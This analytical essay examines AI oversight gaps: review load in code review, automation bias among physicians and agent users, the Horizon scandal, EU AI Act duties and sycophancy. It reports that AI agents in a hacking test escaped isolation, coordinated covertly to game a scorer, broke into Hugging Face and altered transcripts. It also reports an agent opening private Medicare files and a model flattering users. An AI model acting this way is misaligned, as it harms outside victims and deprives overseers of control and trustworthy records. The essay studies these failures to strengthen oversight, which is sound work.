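This argument is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues did not estimate the gap for any real economy, and their prediction that it will widen depends on how quickly checking gets cheaper. If better tools let one expert check a hundred times as much work, the gap might not widen. They accept this and recommend investing in such tools. Their more important point is that firms will make automation cheaper anyway because it is profitable, whereas somebody has to decide to make checking cheaper. This seems plausible and does not depend on the exact formulas.

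### Oversight demand and oversight capacity

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) took a more even-handed view of a narrower subject, the use of AI to do AI research and development. It defined overseeing a process as understanding it and using that understanding to control it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much people can provide, given their expertise, time and tools. People may provide less than they can, because checking costs money or because they are careless. The oversight gap is the demand minus the oversight people actually achieve.

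A company could therefore have a large oversight gap even with many excellent engineers, if it tells them to build new features instead of checking what the agents did. Only the company's priorities would be preventing the checks, so this would be neither a competence gap nor a reach gap.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why automation could narrow the gap. AI systems leave much fuller records than people do, including logs of their actions and often written step-by-step reasoning. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with human researchers, and most of them would object. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, though they may use it to make AI systems more capable, which could increase the demand for oversight. AI tools could do some of the checking. The demand for oversight could also fall if more capable systems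 make fewer mistakes than people do.

They compare this with the history of programming. Early programmers wrote instructions close to the ones the processor carries out. Modern programmers write in languages much further removed from the machine, and a program called a compiler translates their code. They know less about what the processor is doing, yet they build far more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must read everything, but it works because compilers are extremely reliable and because a compiler bug usually affects everyone who uses that compiler, so many people are looking for it. Nobody has yet established that AI agents are reliable in the same way.

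Automation could also widen the gap between what AI systems do and what people can check. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, and possibly more errors. Their results may use unfamiliar mathematics. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice mistakes. If AI progress speeds up, each decision may matter more, and people may have less time to think about it.

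Chan and colleagues look only at whether demand for oversight is rising or falling, not at how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much money or speed to give up for safety. This is a sensible approach, and it lets people agree that the gap has widened even if they disagree about whether it is too wide.

### Ten times the output

Suppose a company's reviewers check 400 items a day, chosen at random, and catch 70% of the errors in them. Its AI agents produce 2,000 items a day, and 2% contain an error, which makes 40 errors a day. The reviewers see about 8 of these and catch 5 or 6, so about 34 go uncaught. If the agents' output rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the reviewers still catch 5 or 6 errors a day, and about 394 go uncaught.

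| Items a day | Error rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 5.6 | 34.4 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 5.6 | 394.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.17% | 34.9 | 0.5 | 34.4 |

In general, the number of errors that stand is

error rate × (items produced − catch rate × items checked)

Better review helps little at the larger scale. If the reviewers caught every error in the items they saw, 392 errors would remain. If the company hired enough people to check all 20,000 items at the same 70% catch rate, 120 would remain, more than three times the original 34. To get back to 34 with the original reviewers, the agents would need an error rate of about 0.17%, less than a tenth of what it was.

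So an agent that produces ten times as much work need not do more harm, if it is accurate enough to leave no more uncorrected mistakes than before. Even the 394 errors might be acceptable if they are trivial and the other 19,600 items are useful. But somebody has to know the error rate, and it gets harder to measure as it falls. The reviewers find several errors a day when the rate is 2%, but only about one every two days when it is 0.17%. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose that auditors question researchers on whether they understand their own AI-assisted work, calculated how many random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It takes 17 if a quarter of the cases are bad and 90 if 5% are. By the same reasoning, even reviewers who never overlook anything would need about 2,600 checks to be 99% sure of seeing one error at a rate of 0.17%.

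How precisely reviewers can measure the error rate depends on how many items they check, and it makes almost no difference whether they draw those from 2,000 items or 20,000. If the agents' error rate suddenly went back up to 2%, the same 400 random checks a day would probably reveal it within a day or two. A doubling from 0.17% would take perhaps a month to show up. That is good enough for many kinds of work, provided the company can still undo a month's worth of errors.

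Random sampling only works if the reviewers know what fraction of errors they miss. They can catch the same number of errors whether the agents make few and the reviewers are good, or the agents make many and the reviewers are bad. The reviewers can test themselves by planting errors, but only errors that somebody knows how to make. Suppose they catch 70% of ordinary mistakes and none of the mistakes that are beyond them. If the agents start making fewer ordinary mistakes, the measured error rate falls and people worry less, even if there are as many difficult mistakes as ever. Random sampling is a good answer when reviewers can't check everything, but when they can't recognize some mistakes, it can make the agents look more reliable than they are.

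If every copy of an agent misreads the same rule, the company may also get thousands of identical mistakes, where a few hundred human clerks would have made a scattering of different ones. Identical mistakes do more damage until someone notices them, but they are easier to spot and to fix afterwards.

A low error rate also doesn't help the people harmed by the remaining errors. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses "accountability lag" for the growing gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. An extra decision may cost almost nothing to make, but someone may still need to review each disputed diagnosis or denied benefit individually. One of the essay's examples is a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on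 each. Patients then had to appeal to get their cases properly reviewed. Even if most of the rejections had been correct, the patients whose claims were wrongly rejected would have had to do most of the work of correcting the errors.

The essay proposes measuring accountability elasticity, or how much an institution's ability to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct itself grows as its operations grow. As in economics, elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, here the change in that ability divided by the change in operations. If operations double while the ability rises by half, the elasticity is 0.5. The essay also suggests a rougher version, asking who would review the extra decisions if use of the system rose a hundredfold, and who could stop it.

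### What happened to code review

Software is a good place to look for data, because companies record who wrote and reviewed each change. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

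The company hit the target in the tenth month. By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. There were only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%, though this doesn't measure how good those reviews are. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

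These percentages are shares of a total that had tripled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that got a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, so by this measure the company's people were doing more careful review than before. In Chan's terms, the oversight achieved rose, but demand for it rose much faster. Pull requests rose by 210% and reviewers by 50%, which gives a crude accountability elasticity of about a quarter, ignoring the AI reviewers.

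It is less clear whether this did any damage. Reviewers rejected about as few pull requests as before. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance and attracted about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, so reviewers do not seem to have been approving them without scrutiny. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures cover short periods and miss defects, serious failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Moreover, developers can only undo a bad change if somebody notices that it is bad. If fewer people read the code, the share of changes undone could stay stable even if quality had fallen.

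It is also a single company, where developers chose when to start using the tools and had no spending limit, so its output probably grew more than a typical firm's would.

Bodkin and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in publicly available AI software. They compared pull requests from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024 with those from late 2025 to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, and a slightly smaller share of those that did. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level where there were signs of AI use and to 46% where there were none. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as Bodkin and colleagues suspect, but longer changes may also need fewer comments per line, and cleaner code needs fewer too. The share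 of pull requests that people reviewed fell below 30% for accounts that used automated tools to submit hundreds a quarter.

Developers do not seem to think that AI reviewers have solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, almost all of whom had used AI in review. Of those who answered, 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their own reading. The survey did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Interviews suggested that people may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, so a correlation between AI review and workload cannot show whether it helps.

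### The Hugging Face incident

In code review, a reach gap builds up slowly. One opened much more suddenly at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing the hacking skills of its models, including one it never meant to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents in environments that should have been isolated. Some of them got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

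OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Without OpenAI intending any of it, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible.

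The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the clearest account of the delay in finding out. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or that it mattered.

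The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had also been affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and began revoking stolen credentials. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about those credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore first noticed suspicious activity eight days after the attack began, and nearly eight weeks after the first recorded sighting of the message board.

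Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI agrees that with hindsight some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response. Of the four conditions of error correction, detection partly worked, since people and software noticed something odd three times but did not recognise what it was. Hindsight makes this look worse than it was, because security teams get many alerts that come to nothing, and a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But being unable to tell the difference is itself a competence problem, because the staff knew what an outside intruder looks like and had much less idea what hundreds of their own agents cooperating would look like.

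The people on call in June could have stopped the test. By 11 July, somebody would have had to notice and act within hours to stop it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that genuine oversight needs enough information about what an agent is doing, enough time to consider it, and the authority to refuse, enforced by the system itself. When agents act faster than people can intervene, people don't have that time, and the information and authority are then of little use.

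The investigation went better than the detection. Because OpenAI had records, METR could work through around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and establish a detailed sequence of events. Investigators of 700 human burglars would be unlikely to have anything similar. This supports Chan and colleagues' argument that agents leave better records. The case also shows the limits of records. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take a person about 29 forty-hour weeks, and the three investigators had six days on site. They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Some communication was missing from their data, and the agents under investigation had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

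Bovens's account of accountability also needs a forum that can question the actor, and METR's position was delicate because it depended on OpenAI's goodwill, somewhat as a minister at court depends on the ruler's. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover and left its own response to the incident outside their remit. It could also remove confidential information from their text, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note saying so. METR stands by its conclusions but admits, to its credit, that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of its judgement calls in drafting.

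The investigation also did not settle why the agents behaved this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks that could take weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's agents did most of the damage in three days.

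OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the activity, but that it had not applied these safeguards in the tests. If that is right, the cause was largely a lack of oversight that OpenAI could have provided, and more monitoring would help. This is OpenAI's own assessment, which METR did not set out to confirm.

### Slower discoveries and less readable reasoning

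The victim of the July attack noticed it quickly, but an earlier incident went undiscovered for about two months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI found this out in August and reported it to the government in September. Opening a file does not crash anything or lock anyone out, so it may go unnoticed unless someone checks the logs. Until the discovery, the people whose information might be in such files could do nothing about it. Finding out earlier would not have undone the access, but it might have limited what happened to the contents.

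Much of the case for optimism depends on being able to read what an agent was thinking, or at least the reasoning it wrote while working, which is often called its chain of thought. METR used this reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack, and OpenAI plans to monitor it more closely as part of its response to the incident. But OpenAI has also said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has become harder to monitor. If the reasoning, which is the most informative part of the log, becomes less informative, a company can keep every log and still know less about why its agents acted as they did. This would be a competence gap, because hiring more people to read the reasoning would not help them understand it.

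## Why people defer to an impressive system

An overseer may have complete logs, and the time and knowledge to understand them, and still accept whatever the system proposes. More staff and better records don't help much if the people using them have stopped forming their own opinions. The right remedy depends on why they defer.

### Four kinds of deference

People defer for at least four reasons. Those who defer from fear disagree but keep quiet because speaking up would have bad consequences for them. Those who defer from awe are impressed by the source, perhaps because it is fluent, confident or brilliant at other things, and take this as evidence that it is right about the matter in hand. Those who defer from reasoned reliance know the source's record on similar questions, and know that it is right more often than they are. The simplest reason is convenience, since accepting an answer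 takes less effort than checking it.

People may defer to a system out of fear of blame, trust in its record, awe or convenience, and these motives look the same from outside. Suppose a loan officer approves whatever a scoring system recommends. If she starts to override it once her manager promises not to blame her, she was afraid. If she takes more care over farm loans after learning that nobody has tested the system on them, she was relying on its record. If that news makes no difference to her because the system seems so clever, she is in awe of it. If she begins to disagree with it once she can open the applicant's file with one click, she was deferring because checking the file was inconvenient.

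In most real cases, people defer for more than one reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which suggests convenience played a part. Those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer, which could reflect awe or good past experience.

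Even when a system cannot punish anybody, people may defer to it because they fear their employer. An officer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain the mistake alone, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the system. This gives her a reason to keep quiet about her doubts.

The bigger difference is that a courtier sees the error and says nothing, whereas a user often misses it, so the remedies differ. People who stay silent need protection for speaking up, such as a confidential channel or a rule against retaliation. People who miss the error need help judging for themselves, such as training, independent information, or time to form a view before they see the system's. An anonymous survey could show an organisation which problem it has, because people who are hiding their opinions will answer differently in private, and people who missed the error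 won't.

### Reasonable deference that removes the check

A simple example shows what reasoned reliance costs. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 95% of cases. A human reviewer is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, so a case that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. In 1,000 cases they will on average do this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
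|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 |

The reviewer and the system disagree 230 times, and the reviewer is right in 40 of those cases. If she always defers, all 50 of the system's errors remain, including the 40 she could have caught. If she always overrides, she fixes those 40 but adds 190 new errors, for a total of 200. Without other information, she should expect the system to be right in about 83% of their disagreements, so it makes sense for her to defer each time.

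Consider a reviewer who checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions made by a system that is right 95% of the time, when she would be right 80% of the time on her own. In any single case, she has good reason to defer. But if she defers in all of them, her review never changes an outcome, and her employer could get the same 50 errors without her. Her employer also loses a warning signal. If she recorded her own answers and her errors were independent of the system's, she would disagree with it about 230 times, rising to 290 if its accuracy fell to 85%. If she defers before forming a view, she reports no disagreements in either case.

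She does better to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again than to always defer or always override. If she sends the 230 disputed cases to a slower, more reliable check, it will find 40 of the 50 errors with less than a quarter of the work of checking every case. The other 10 get through because she and the system were both wrong. Overriding on the spot also helps if she can pick out the disputes in which she is more likely right than wrong.

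A real reviewer would probably catch fewer than 40, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so her errors are unlikely to be independent of the system's. Independence also requires her to reach her answer without seeing the system's, and many products show the system's answer first.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people deliberately wrong advice. In one trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about 70% did,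 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half got error-free recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect the misled physicians from bad advice. It cannot show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. It also cannot show whether these physicians did worse than they would have done alone, because it compared bad advice with good advice.

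Experience offers some protection against deferring to an impressive system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Ten right answers are a very short record, so the radiologists probably relied on the system more out of awe than reason.

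Evidence that only looks good can mislead even people who check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. With the system's help, their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

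But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up the correct answer in only 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, compared with 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom the AI had already half convinced may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the physicians looked at the evidence and misjudged it, so the problem wasn't laziness, and telling them to check the sources would not have helped.

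One remedy has done fairly well in a trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from a newer OpenAI model. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. They scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The score for each case was an average from three other language models, so the physicians still depended on AI to know when to be suspicious, and it would fail them on any mistake that all the models share.

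### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the user's own thinking. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person delegates one step but still does the reasoning.

Researchers gave 1,372 people short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. They didn't know that it gave the right answer on about half the puzzles and confidently argued for the tempting wrong one on the rest.

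In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer in about 80% of cases. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by almost 12 points, and it did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

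The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered, because some of those who "followed" the chatbot's wrong answer would have reached it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a cleaner measure. It includes people who never opened the chat, and if the chatbot had no effect on them, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points among those who did. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people did slightly better on average than they did alone, at about 51% (the average of 71.0% and 31.5%) compared with 45.8%. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

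In their third experiment, participants who earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right, rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, against 20% for a control group. They also followed its correct answers more often. People can evidently judge answers better when they are paid for accuracy and get quick feedback. But these participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for, and in many real decisions, such as those about a loan or a diagnosis, people don't find out whether they were right for months or years.

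### Too little trust

People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency usually called algorithm aversion. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

In the dermatology experiment, there were 171 decisions in which the physician started out wrong and the AI was right, and in 61 of those the physician did not take the advice. In another 48 the physician started out right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician switched to the AI's answer. Too little trust therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as too much trust. Physicians ended up right in 141 of these 219 decisions. They faced the same dilemma as the reviewer in the worked example, because always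 following the AI would have made them right in 171 decisions, but they would have caught none of its 48 errors, instead of 31.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found the purest form of automation bias in about 7% of cases. More often, the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Automation bias was not more frequent under time pressure, although there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

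Harmful deference was rarer still in a larger trial of AI help with lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and in 477 of them they went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%), which is one reason harm was rare. Even among those 120, only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

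Harmful deference ranges from around a tenth of the AI's errors in one trial to a large majority in others. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle why. One plausible reason is that the dermatologists and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, whereas the puzzle-solvers could go straight to the chatbot. The doctors were also specialists working in their own field. If these differences explain the gap, the fourth premise of the argument about rulers, that deference removes some of the remaining checks, holds much better for people without expertise or a prior view than for experts who form an opinion first. However, experts who form an opinion first then stick to some of their own mistakes.

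### Approving without reading

Overseeing AI agents is often duller than diagnosis. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. To find out what people would do with a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

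Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it benefited if human review looked bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But one would expect a decline within the session if people stop reading. The writer Cory Doctorow predicted that the job of reviewing each decision of a mostly reliable machine "inevitably becomes 'just press the green button'" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

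The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that an agent might get more real scrutiny by asking rarely, about decisions that matter, than by asking a hundred times a day. There are fewer plans than commands to review, plans concern things the user cares about, and a programmer can judge a plan without decoding a command.

Users seem to start deferring to a system on their own as they gain experience with it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which discusses an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. They now watch for trouble instead of vetting each step, which may well be a better use of their attention. But this only works if they notice the trouble,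 and an agent that quietly does the wrong thing gives them little reason to step in.

### Outargued

A user may also defer because the system has convinced her, which will feel to her like using her own judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four persuasion experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

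The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after coaching that included practice against the same AI, it still beat them by about 4 points.

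The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its normal messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limit, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not they were accurate. People could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

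In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers discussing public policy or charity with a stranger, so the results don't show that an AI could talk an auditor out of a finding in her own field. They do suggest that an overseer shouldn't try to settle a dispute with an AI by arguing at its pace. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, a small example of AI producing more work than people can review. Short answers, with more time between them, would help the overseer more than debating skill.

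### The Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon scandal in Britain involved ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it shows what happens when a whole set of institutions defers to a computer. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, supplied by a subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them liable for many losses. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

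Bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, created false shortfalls. One, named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, could freeze the screen while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of cash. Each further press of the enter key recorded the delivery again, and in Dalmellington this produced a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

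Subpostmasters noticed problems with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and the losses were real. The legal bill of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

The law made such outcomes more likely. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence because they had no access to Fujitsu's error records.

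The legal presumption that computers work correctly turns reasoned reliance into a rule. The relevant statistic is the share of reported shortfalls that are real, but the presumption sounds sensible because most computers work most of the time. Suppose that among 10,000 branches, the software creates a false shortfall at 50 a year and thieves create a real one at another 50. The software is correct for 99.5% of the branches, yet half the subpostmasters with shortfalls are innocent.

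The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*), and 236 people went to prison (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*). Some pleaded guilty to crimes that never happened. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

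Correction came mainly from outside the Post Office. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and more than 500 later sued the Post Office together. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, it spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault. They won in 2019, when the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the highly unusual step of quashing hundreds more by statute.

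A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard 298 witnesses. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered the harm and the compensation. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. He also concluded that some senior and more junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system was capable of error, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He left the question of blame to a later volume, as The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* noted.

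People inside the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of bugs and kept quiet or played them down, as courtiers do. Judges and juries seem to have sincerely believed the computer, as users do. Protection for whistleblowers would have helped with the insiders, while the courts needed a way to test the evidence. The subpostmasters fit neither description. They saw the errors and reported them repeatedly, but nobody with the power to act believed them. Braver witnesses and better training would not have been enough without a forum that seriously weighed the subpostmasters' testimony against the computer evidence.

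Reform has been slow. Around 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and more than £1 billion had been paid out by June 2025, but Williams described unjustifiable delays. His first volume made 19 recommendations. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page links to a public dashboard that tracks progress on the inquiry's recommendations. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported criticism of the welfare department's slow review of about 100 prosecutions it had brought against subpostmasters. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, a quarter of a century after Parliament's repeal had left courts relying on it.

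### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff, lenders use to assess credit, and police use for certain purposes. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

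The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it or override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biological features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

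The experiments suggest that some safeguards on the list are stronger than others. The power to override and the stop button help overseers who have noticed an error. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still scored lower when given flawed advice. Article 14 does not expressly call for overseers to record their own answer before seeing the system's, or for providers to measure how often overseers catch planted mistakes. Either practice could still be part of a measure that matches the risk, and regulators or standards could make this explicit.

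These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act would probably not have covered Horizon, because conventional accounting software of its kind does not count as AI.

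### The flattered user

In the comparison with courts, the user can also be the ruler and the AI the courtier who tells her what she wants to hear. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable, praising bad ideas and encouraging users' anger and doubts. OpenAI later explained that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had done what good advisers should and said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its measurements and user trials, which looked good.

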